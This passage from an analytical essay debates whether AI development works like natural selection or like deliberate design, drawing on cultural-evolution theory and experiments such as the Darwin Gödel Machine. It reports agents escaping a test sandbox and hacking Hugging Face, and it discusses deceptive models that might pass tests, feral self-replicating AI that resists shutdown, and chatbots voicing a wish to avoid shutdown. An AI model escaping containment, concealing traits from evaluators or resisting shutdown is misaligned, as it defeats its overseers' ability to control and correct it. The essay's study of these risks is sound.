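The chess example disproves the claim that every increase in capability weakens control. But it provides little evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves. *The Selfish Machine?* itself describes such a program as having no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and predicts strong incentives to build systems that have such a conception.

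Boudry's answer also concerns motives, while much of the objection concerns abilities. A system could defeat a safeguard while single-mindedly pursuing its assigned task. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay pointed to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models, without needing any malice, broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues maintained that usefulness trades off against controllability, but they did not discuss chess programs.

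An experiment from October 2026 is relevant to the idea that selecting for one trait can change another. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave hard arithmetic problems to populations of 20 AI agents. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions that tell a model how to behave. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts.

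After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined mistakes, and fallen from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for tokens, where wrong answers were not fined. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, so selecting against long answers also selected against correct ones. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator". The agents never learned the rules of their market, so they can't have been scheming.

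As a check, the researchers ran populations in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in these populations rose to 67 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. Rewording alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse.

The researchers set the rules and controlled all the copying, so this was domestication, yet it produced a harmful trait that no rule rewarded. That supports Müller and colleagues' claim about linked traits, but not their specific prediction about intelligence and escape. A customer who checked the answers would have noticed the problem quickly.

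### Judging systems by what they do

In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry largely grants that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Müller and colleagues expect tests to miss rare disasters for this reason. Boudry accepts that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but says breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics.

The precedent shows that people can domesticate what they don't understand, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. Boudry and Friederich mention potato breeders whose new varieties turned out to be poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, whereas a company may run a faulty model on thousands of machines at once. Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point.

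A second problem with testing arises when the test measures the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model it with a population whose members choose between two actions. The first action succeeds with probability p, and a share f of the population chooses it. The population grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. Otherwise its typical growth factor per generation falls to a fraction G of the best possible:

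$$G=\left(\frac{f}{p}\right)^{p}\left(\frac{1-f}{1-p}\right)^{1-p}$$

Suppose each action succeeds half the time, but the evaluator scores agents as though the first succeeded 80 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the population chooses the first action, the population's typical growth factor per generation is about 2 per cent below the best possible. As the agents' scores rise, that share moves towards 80 per cent and growth falls towards 20 per cent below the best possible.

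Lo and Zhao assume an evaluator with the wrong target and prove that agents reach that target sooner when they generate and test more variants of themselves. Natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. Because the model assumes the evaluator's mistake, it can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are. It does show that foresight in selection doesn't protect a population when the selectors have the wrong target.

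### Whether deception shows selection at work

An AI system that understands how people select it might hide traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich (2025) found this argument close to circular, because a system must already be selfish to have a selfish motive worth hiding, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They argue that a Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it.

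In his 2026 essays, Boudry adds that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from people who deceive. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will write declarations of love in a romance. He notes that companies respond to such behaviour by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases.

Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry replies that these systems only appear to deceive. A moth does not know that its wing pattern fools predators, but the pattern still helps its genes spread, because moths that fool predators leave more offspring. He argues that a language model in use does not benefit in this way, because its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

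Boudry has the stronger position on the origins of AI deception, because nobody in the exchange describes a population in which deceptive models outcompeted honest ones over many generations and passed the trait on. But this doesn't answer the safety concern, since a chatbot can mislead people wherever the deception came from.

His claim that models have no stake also fits poorly with his remark about retraining. If developers drop the versions they catch deceiving people, whether a version survives depends on what they can detect, and they may keep a deceptive version that passes every test. This could select for concealment if successors inherited the tendency and developers kept building on them. No one in the exchange shows that this is happening.

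### Copying outside human control

All sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human control could be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call such systems feral. If the copies also varied, blind selection could begin, and Boudry and Friederich would then expect AI systems that seek power and resist being switched off. This is close to what Hendrycks fears. Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or malice.

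They disagree about how near this is. Müller and colleagues point to the cases of unauthorised self-copying, while Boudry argues that current development remains domesticated. Even the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrite their own code, survive or disappear according to tests that people chose. Boudry also rejects the suggestion that selection becomes blind when many users and companies do the selecting, since thousands of independent farmers bred the crops of medieval Europe.

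They also disagree about what would happen after an escape. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove feral systems would favour those best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones.

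That comparison is reassuring only as long as feral AI needs people to keep its computers running, as a parasite needs its host. Competitors for the same resources have less reason to spare each other. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

Feral AI systems might be less dangerous at first because their ancestors were domesticated. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that returned to the wild, reports that domestication can make an organism less able to thrive there. Even so, many feral populations have established themselves.

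The two sides also differ on how to act while the danger is uncertain. Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration and argue that, when society could collapse, regulators should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out what people lose by going without a technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry is still open to regulating AI, as with other dangerous research.

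## The case that culture does not evolve by selection at all

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about what selection will do to AI systems, but both assume that selection applies to them. The psychologist Liane Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, rejects that assumption even for human culture. She accepts that culture evolves, since ideas and tools build on earlier ones and become better suited to their uses, but she denies that selection drives this change. Although she wrote about people rather than language models, the dispute over breeders and ecosystems starts from the wrong theory if she is right.

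### The puzzle Darwin had to solve

Animals rarely pass on what they acquire during their lives, yet species become better adapted over time. Darwin explained this by looking at populations instead of individuals. A population can adapt as useful inherited traits become more common in it.

Gabora explains why acquired traits disappear by using the mathematician John von Neumann's account of what a machine needs to reproduce itself. The machine needs a code that it can read as instructions for building a new machine, and that it can copy into the new machine, without interpreting it, so that the new one can reproduce too. Cells use DNA in both ways. They read it to build a body, and they copy it into eggs and sperm, where Weismann's barrier shields it from what happens to the body.

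Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Acquired change is much faster than inherited change. An animal can learn several things in a day, but selection needs at least a generation to alter a population.
2. If offspring kept what their parents acquired, the fast process would drown out the slow one. Selection therefore explains change only where the inheritance of acquired traits is negligible.
3. Culture has no code of von Neumann's kind. A city plan produces a city, not more city plans.
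4. All cultural traits are therefore acquired, and people keep them. Once somebody had put a handle on a cup, later cups could have handles.
5. Acquired change, and not selection, therefore explains how culture evolves.

Gabora (2011) offers an everyday test in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*. Suppose you hear an idea from a friend, put it in your own words, improve it, and then tell me. If culture evolved by natural selection, I would receive your friend's original version, without your changes.

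The argument depends on step 2, which is too strong. Darwin believed that animals pass on some effects of use and disuse, but still thought natural selection was the main cause of change. The RNA strands in Spiegelman's experiment had no body separate from their code, so any lasting change to a strand's sequence could pass into its copies. The resistant strand could still outcompete the others because such changes were rare and undirected. Selection can therefore work without a shielded code, as long as directed change between copyings doesn't overwhelm it.

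Gabora's second argument concerns that directed change. Natural selection relies on many variants generated more or less at random, so that one is likely to be an improvement by luck. She grants that the variation need not be truly random, provided a random distribution describes it well, but argues that human ideas don't meet even this looser condition. Memory stores related things in overlapping groups of brain cells, so a problem tends to call up relevant knowledge, and people think of a few promising solutions instead of thousands of arbitrary ones. To the extent that new variants are biased in one direction, she attributes the resulting change to that bias and not to selection.

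This argument applies to AI at least as well as to human culture, because engineers aim at improvements. But the phrase "to the extent" makes the argument a matter of degree, so directed variation can explain much of an improvement while selection explains some of it.

### Communal exchange

Gabora takes her alternative from research on the origin of life. A genetic code is unlikely to have appeared by chance at the beginning, so many researchers think that protocells, the forerunners of cells, were networks of molecules that helped one another to form. Without a code, these networks duplicated their parts piecemeal, split, and exchanged material with their neighbours, keeping some of what they picked up. According to an estimate she cites, this process, called communal exchange, lasted several hundred million years before life crossed the "Darwinian threshold", when the genetic code made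 natural selection possible.

She proposes that culture has not crossed that threshold. On her account, the unit that evolves is a person's worldview, the web of ideas and beliefs through which they understand the world. Worldviews evolve by communal exchange, in which everyone's worldview changes as people talk, read and use one another's inventions, whereas in natural selection some types multiply at the expense of others. She does not count competition between brands in a shop as selection, because it is not competition between instructions for building things that reproduce. A brand can also still influence how people think after everyone has stopped selling it.

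Her computer model EVOC offers some support. In it, simulated agents invent actions and imitate their neighbours, and the actions improve even though no agent is born or dies. A selectionist could still describe this as selection, because the agents evaluate ideas and carry out the successful ones, so some actions will probably spread more than others.

Gabora also discusses a study in which the biologists Tëmkin and Eldredge applied methods for reconstructing the ancestry of species to two musical instruments, the cornet and the Baltic psaltery, which is a plucked string instrument. Historians know a good deal about how both instruments developed, so Tëmkin and Eldredge could check the results. The family trees were distorted because the methods treat similarity as evidence of a shared ancestor, but instrument makers borrow from other lineages and sometimes reach the same solution independently.

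The finding counts against drawing culture as a tree, but much less against selection. Gabora reports that three sequenced genomes of the gut bacterium *E. coli* share fewer than 40 per cent of their genes because of gene exchange, yet she regards natural selection as a reasonable approximation for living things.

She does not apply communal exchange to language models, though the idea would fit them well. Rival models learn from much the same web pages, some of which earlier models wrote. Laboratories read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. A chatbot that has been shut down can still influence later ones through the text it left behind, much as a discontinued brand still influences people.

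### Units, laws and ordinary history

Lewontin, whose 1970 conditions allowed for cultural inheritance, later criticized Darwinian theories of culture. In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued that theorists had not shown what the units of culture are or what laws govern their inheritance.

Genes are countable, and Mendel's laws predict how often a trait will appear among the offspring of two parents. A religion or a language is not a bundle of separate items that each person either has or lacks. What children take from it depends on their schools, their class and who holds power, and no general law predicts the result. Fracchia and Lewontin complained that modellers make up simple rules of transmission in place of such a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still finds few signs of consensus about what evolves in cultural evolution.

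Gabora illustrates the problem with a couch inspired by the board game Scrabble, which has a ledge for a seat and cushions shaped like letters. One could say the couch descends from Scrabble, from earlier couches, or from both. The ledge on which Scrabble players stand their letters may itself have come from the idea of a chair.

The lack of units is a more serious problem than the lack of laws, since nobody can count the descendants of a thing without knowing where it begins and ends. Darwin had no laws either. He published in 1859 without knowing about genes, and his theory still explained a great deal before biologists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900.

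Fracchia and Lewontin were not writing about AI, but a model family has clearer units than most human traditions. A model's weights are a file, so anyone with two models' weights can check whether they are identical. Developers who adapt published weights also often name the model they started from. The ancestry of a fine-tuned model can therefore be much clearer than that of the Scrabble couch.

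That clarity doesn't extend far beyond the weights. Models also take data, methods and text from many sources, which companies often keep secret. The behaviours that make up AI culture, such as flattering the user, are no easier to divide into units than human customs. The objection is therefore weak against a theory about weights but much stronger against one about AI culture.

Fracchia and Lewontin also asked what evolutionary theory adds to ordinary history. A historian who wants to know why a custom spread looks at who adopted it, what they hoped to gain and who could compel them. After that, calling the custom "fit" may add nothing. Nettle (2017) observes in *Hanging On To The Edges* that after about forty years of cultural evolutionary theory, the journals of sociology, history and anthropology are not full of calculations of cultural fitness.

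The sociologist W. G. Runciman defended the theory in *Culture does evolve*, a reply to Fracchia and Lewontin. He argued that evolutionary biology already combines the two kinds of explanation, because it accounts for particular events and also finds general patterns. A biologist can describe how a finch species reached an island and still use selection to explain its beak.

Runciman shows that history and selection are compatible, but not that selection adds anything to the explanation of a given case. If a company's records show that it retired a model because it cost too much to run, "low fitness" only renames that reason. Selection is more useful when many separate decisions have a result that nobody intended. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, a charge for each token left the agents much worse at arithmetic, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. A list of the agents that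 went bankrupt would not have explained the decline.

### Guided variation

Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson answered several of these objections in *Five Misunderstandings about Cultural Evolution* (2008). They rejected the claims that Darwinian models need cultural units that copy themselves exactly, as genes nearly do, and that selection matters only when variation is random. They argued that selection can act on any variation, whether or not it is random.

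Their models had in fact allowed for directed change since the 1980s, under the name of guided variation. A person copies a skill from somebody else, improves it by trial and error, and passes on the improved version. In its simplest form, the model is:

$$\bar{x}' = \bar{x} + a\,(H-\bar{x})$$

Here x̄ is the population's average for some trait and x̄′ is the average after one round of copying and learning. H is the value that learning favours, and a is the share of the gap between their trait value and H that each learner closes.

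Suppose archers do best with a bow that takes 60 pounds of force to draw, while the average bow takes 40. Each new maker copies an existing bow and closes a quarter of the gap to 60 pounds. The average rises to 45 pounds, then to just under 49, and after ten rounds it is nearly 59. Every maker has the same number of pupils, so none of the improvement comes from selection.

Guided variation shows that Darwinian models don't have to treat people as passive imitators. It doesn't show that culture evolves by selection, because learning causes all the change in this example. The example also illustrates how learning can drown out selection, as Gabora describes. If two lineages of makers start 20 pounds apart, they will be less than 5 pounds apart after five rounds, leaving little difference for selection to act on.

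Another model shows how selection can still matter. Henrich and Boyd imagined beliefs about the moon on a scale from 0 (the moon has emotions, and its colour shows its mood) to 1 (the moon is a rock whose colour depends on the physics of light). Beliefs in between are harder to hold, so people soon move to one end or the other. This strong personal learning produces two distinct variants that selection can act on, and the balance between them then depends on whom people copy.

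Both outcomes are possible in AI, which none of these authors discusses. If every laboratory trains its models for the same test, the models will tend to become alike, and customers will have little to choose between. If some laboratories aim for cheap models and others for accurate ones, engineers will have created two kinds, and customers' choices will affect how common each becomes.

### Gabora's answer

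Gabora replied to each of the five points. She found the moon model psychologically unrealistic, because nobody believes that the moon's colour is 23 per cent controlled by its emotions. She added that people's ideas usually become more complex with time, not simpler. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't refute the mathematical point, which requires only some trait with two stable options and unstable mixtures between them.

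Her main reply was that Henrich, Boyd and Richerson treat cumulative change as if it were natural selection. Improvements can also accumulate when people learn something, improve it and pass it on. She is right, and the bow makers are an example. This also weakens Buskes's view that culture is essentially Darwinian because cumulative selection produces it, since we can easily observe the accumulation without knowing whether selection produced it.

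Gabora agreed with her opponents that an idea's spread doesn't prove its merit, since a harmful practice can spread because successful people follow it. But she doubted that anyone could measure cultural fitness. The *Mona Lisa*'s fitness might be the number of its prints, its admirers, or the people who have tried to copy the smile. A new pesticide has one value for its inventor, another for the farmer, and another for a child who plays in trees sprayed with it. She also argued that culture has no clear generations, because an idea that seemed dead can come back into fashion.

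The last objection proves little. A company can restore a retired model from stored weights, but seeds can also sprout after centuries in the ground, and botanists still speak of generations of plants. Fitness is harder to define, but one workable measure for model weights is the number of later models that developers build on them. This measure leaves out much of a model's influence, including any influence through the text it produces.

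Gabora also accused Darwinian theorists of studying who copies whom while neglecting the creative work that produces things worth copying. She wrote that few people try to imitate the *Mona Lisa*, the steam engine or quantum mechanics. The steam engine is a poor example, because manufacturers built thousands of them, and a theory of selection could help explain why some designs became standard and others disappeared.

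### What a model lineage keeps and discards

Gabora's fourth step is that culture keeps what people acquire. Whether this is true of AI depends on how developers build the next model. If they start from the old model's weights, the new model keeps what the old one learned unless further training overwrites it. Human culture has no equivalent, because teachers can't copy what they've learned directly into a pupil's brain.

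If developers instead train the successor from new random weights, they discard what the old weights contained and keep the code, data and methods. This case fits a comparison that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes compares the human genome to the code for training a program, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking and behaviour to the trained program. Nothing in this comparison corresponds to evolution, because engineers write the code.

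Byrnes argued against the idea that an automated search would invent AGI much as evolution invented the brain. He pointed out that people had directly invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, a procedure a system uses to improve from data. Automated search suits programs that are very complicated but take little computation to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. But learning algorithms suit human design, because they rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer.

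In this second case, the training code resembles a germ line because it can stay the same while the model learns. The separation is incomplete, however, because engineers study how the old model behaved before they revise the code, and distillation can pass what that model learned to its successor.

Conversations usually don't change a model's weights, so the model also loses what it works out in them unless someone stores it as a memory or adds the conversation to later training data. Model lineages therefore discard some acquired changes, which Gabora assumes culture does not do. Developers can decide which changes to keep, whereas no animal controls the mechanism that discards its acquired changes.

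Byrnes's point supports the claim that variation in AI is directed, but it doesn't show that selection is absent. Several laboratories can each design a good algorithm, and they may then all adopt the same one. Design explains why that algorithm works, but it isn't enough to explain why it replaced the others.

### The premises in dispute

To accept a selectionist account of AI, Gabora would have to give up the premise that selection explains nothing important once acquired traits are inherited. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same model, one to give brief answers and the other to give long ones. Both traits are acquired, but if most later developers build on the brief model, brief answers will become more common because that model was copied more. She could refuse to call this selection, since the models did not inherit the difference through a code shielded from acquired changes. The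 dispute would then be about the word "selection", and the difference in copying would still need an explanation.

Fracchia and Lewontin would have to accept that some cultural products, including model weights, come in units that people can count and trace, but they could still deny that habits and values come in such units.

Defenders of cultural selection would have to stop inferring selection from accumulated improvement. To credit selection with a particular change in AI systems, they would need to show how much of the change came from some variants being copied more than others, and how much developers had already built in. The Price equation can separate these two contributions.

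## Does deliberate design replace selection?

The better developers can predict what a change will do, the more of a model they can design deliberately. Suppose a laboratory is considering ten recipes for training its next model. If its engineers know which recipe will work best, they will use only that one. Selection between versions then explains nothing about the resulting model, because there were no other versions to select from. If the engineers don't know which recipe is best, they have to train several versions, test them and drop the poor ones. The model they release then has its traits partly because other versions failed.

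### Degrees of foresight

Critics of Darwinian theories of culture often argue that culture can't evolve in Darwin's sense because evolution is blind and people are not. Mesoudi (2007), in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, replied that this argument confuses foresight with clairvoyance. He accepts that if inventors were clairvoyant, all their inventions would work and selection would have nothing to select. But real inventors reason from past experience and are often wrong.

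He also denies that biology is entirely blind. The classic evidence for blind mutation is Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test of 1943. They grew many separate colonies of bacteria, then exposed each to a virus. If the virus had caused resistance, every colony should have shown a similar amount of it. Instead the colonies varied, as they would if resistant mutants had appeared by chance before the virus arrived, early in some colonies and late in others. Later experiments qualified this result by showing that starving *E. coli* cells mutate faster, just when a new ability would be most useful, although the extra mutations are no more likely to be good ones. Rats that fall ill associate the illness with a taste or smell more readily than with a sight or sound, and they are usually right because food is the most likely cause.

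These examples show that selection can coexist with some foresight, but engineers have much more. The rat's bias reflects dangers that its ancestors met, whereas people can imagine situations that have never occurred. Mesoudi concedes this difference, so his case depends mainly on how badly people predict. Thomas Edison meant his 1877 phonograph for office dictation and opposed its use for music, which became its main purpose. People also tend to underestimate how long tasks will take. Mesoudi admits that researchers on both sides may be picking the stories that suit them.

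The phonograph also shows that designers can foresee some results of their work but not others. Edison's machine recorded and played back sound as he intended, but he was wrong about what people would want it for. Similarly, AI developers can be fairly confident that training a model on more code will make it better at coding. They have more trouble predicting which product customers will choose, or side effects such as some chatbots' stronger expressed wish to avoid shutdown.

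Foresight is a matter of degree. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, measures it by the coupling between variation and selection. At one end, the causes of new variants are uncorrelated with the standard used to select among them. At the other, every change is an improvement, so there are no failures to discard. Dietrich places human creativity in between and treats waste, such as false theories and unsold paintings, as the sign of selection.

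A small calculation shows what selection adds at different points on this scale. Suppose engineers make n versions of a model and keep the best one. If the versions' true quality follows a bell curve and the test measures it accurately, the expected improvement over the old model is:

$$\text{gain} = d + c_n s$$

Here d is the average improvement of the versions, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and c_n depends only on the number of versions. For ten versions it is about 1.54.

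If the ten versions are 5 points better than the old model on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the best of them should be about 8 points better. Design supplies 5 of those points and selection supplies 3. Suppose instead that the engineers understand so little that their versions are 5 points worse on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The best should still be about 10 points better than the old model, and selection accounts for the whole gain. Improving the average version therefore doesn't make selection redundant unless the engineers also remove the differences between versions.

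### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) looked for directed change in a population of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model weights. Uploaders can record which model they started from, and these records form family trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen children, but only two of them have descendants. This unequal success could be selection if the two models' traits caused it.

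Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata, a short record of details such as its licence, task and languages, as a stand-in for DNA. They scored the similarity of two records from 0 to 1 by counting the terms in each and giving rare terms more weight. They also tried two other measures, and repeated all three on the model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. The general pattern was the same each time.

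Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as relatives should. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Random mutation would produce the opposite result, with siblings closer to their parent than to each other. If a parent has 100 traits and two children each change ten of them at random, each child shares 90 traits with the parent but only about 81 with its sibling, because each has made its own changes. If both children change the same ten traits in the same way, they share all 100 with each other and only 90 with the parent. Siblings can therefore be closer to each other than to their parent only if many of their changes agree.

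Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. The child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 cases of inheritance. Laufer and colleagues searched for the ordering of the twenty most common licences in which the most changes run from an earlier licence to a later one. The best ordering fits 84 per cent of the changes. If changes ran equally often both ways, no ordering could fit much more than half. Most changes were from restrictive commercial licences, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, towards permissive ones, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. The task changed in 23 per cent of cases, and one ordering of tasks fits 95 per cent of those changes.

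This is good evidence of direction in what people write about their models, but much weaker evidence of direction in the models themselves, because Laufer and colleagues did not examine weights or behaviour. Two models with identical records may behave quite differently.

Shared software could also produce the sibling pattern. Many developers use the same fine-tuning tools, which fill in the same fields and write the same sentences in each model's card. About 30 per cent of derivative models have cards labelled as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues conclude in the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that the platform's tools shape how derivative models develop. A fine-tuned model's metadata also includes a tag naming its parent. Siblings share this tag and the parent lacks it, so the tag alone would make siblings look more alike unless the analysis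 excluded it.

Even if the models themselves change in a consistent direction, they aren't necessarily improving. A looser licence or a shorter model card saves the uploader trouble but doesn't make the model better. The trees also leave out failures. A developer may train ten versions and upload only the best, and this selection would look exactly like directed variation to anyone who saw only the uploads.

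### AlphaEvolve and other systems that mutate programs

Researchers can see the failures when a computer runs the whole process. In several recent systems, a language model writes new versions of a program and an automatic test selects among them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that an early example, Evolution through Large Models, uses language models as "intelligent mutation operators". Their variants are very different from random typing errors, because the model has learned from a great deal of code and usually sees the parent program and how well it performed.

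The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May of that year. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It rediscovered the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and found a better one in 20 per cent.

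People still do a lot of the design, but much of that work goes into the test used to select variants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, the experts were directing the selection and leaving the model to generate most of the variants.

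AlphaEvolve's successes don't show how much selection contributed, because a good enough language model might have found the same solutions without it. To find out, researchers have to remove selection and measure how much worse the system performs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine allows such a comparison. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such a proof would amount to perfect foresight. In practice nobody can prove this about a realistic AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

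They started with one coding agent, a simple program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The language model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the program around it changes. Each of the 80 rounds has three steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code.
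3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two sets of problems. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real software projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed, which AI researchers call ablation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

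| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive; each agent builds on the latest working one | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version without an archive comes closest to design without selection. It has a capable language model, a clear aim and logs to learn from, and its only filter removes agents that can no longer edit code. It gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, while the full system gained 30 and 24. Many of the informed changes were bad. Even in the full system, only 51.3 per cent of new agents on SWE-bench kept the basic ability to edit code.

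The comparison is somewhat unfair to design, because an engineer who makes a program worse will usually go back to the earlier version, and this system can't. But an engineer who goes back is also practicing selection, by keeping the better of two versions.

Always picking the top scorer also did worse than the full system. Twice, the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent. Strict selection would have eliminated that line, but the archive kept it available, although nobody knew then that it would lead anywhere.

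The quality of the designer also mattered. When the starting agent, rather than the improved agents, wrote every change, the SWE-bench score reached only 39 per cent. Selection had helped to produce the improved agents, so the contributions of design and selection can't simply be added together.

The scores overstate the gains somewhat. The best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided the search, but only 30.7 per cent of the full set. The starting agent solved about 14 per cent of both, so roughly a third of the apparent gain came from luck or from fitting those particular exercises. The rest seems real. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent on a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent on the same model.

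In this system, people fixed the rules for choosing parents. Some later systems, including Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This attempts to add some foresight to selection by favouring agents likely to have good descendants over those that merely score well now.

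### When selecting parents adds little

In mathematics, selection among parents can matter much less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best one. The second also showed the model a random handful of its earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, and the second did so on six.

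People's choices often mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower numbers are better, every method improved the best known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known way to pack circles into a square in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

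Both crude methods still select, because they keep only the best program at the end. But they don't select parents by score, which would let the search build on its own successes, as Buskes requires of a Darwinian process. So on these problems, informed variation with a single round of selection did about as well as a more fully Darwinian search.

One likely reason for the difference from the Darwin Gödel Machine is that a bad change there damages the agent that has to make the next change, whereas a poor program in the mathematical problems doesn't affect the language model that writes the next one. None of the ablations tests the simplest alternative, having the starting agent rewrite itself 80 separate times and keeping the best result. Some of the archive's advantage may therefore come from having many attempts to choose from, and not from building on earlier successes.

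*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, including ShinkaEvolve. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the typical winning program was only four to six steps from the starting one. Most of the effort went into branches that died out. By Dietrich's criterion, this much waste is a sign of selection.

But waste is a poor measure of how much selection achieves. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, so some of the waste was repetition. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimisation routine to adjust their numerical settings. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program equalled or beat the final result of the whole run, so the late rounds had achieved little that routine tuning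 couldn't. The tuning routine also tries out values and keeps the best, though, so it doesn't rely on foresight either.

### The same selection with different sources of variants

The opposite experiment keeps selection constant and changes the source of the variants. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the same starting populations and the same selection rule on eight tasks, such as finding short routes between cities and discovering equations that fit data. In each of 30 generations, the model produced ten offspring from parents in the top fifth of the population.

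The models' final results differed widely. Those that were good at solving a problem without search generally did better, but this explained only part of the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started out about equally good on a route-finding task with 60 cities. Gemini then kept improving, while Mistral produced many novel routes that brought no improvement.

Across the tasks, novelty did not predict success. The best predictor was how often a run beat its own previous record, which explained about twice as much of the variation as the models' initial skill. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run that keeps setting records is likely to finish with a good score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment, in which they mixed models to change how a run refined its solutions and the results changed as they had predicted.

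The weaker models came closer to Gabora's description of selection, in which one of many random variants happens to work. They made large jumps that occasionally produced breakthroughs, separated by long periods without progress. The stronger models made small, well-informed changes that selection could accumulate. In these experiments, selection was more productive when variation was better directed.

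Selection may contribute less as models improve. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the strongest models in the experiment, but current models are far more capable and may get more right at the first attempt. Researchers could check this by repeating the ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine with newer models. If selection does contribute less, the gap between the full system and the version without an archive should shrink.

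### Predictions recorded before training

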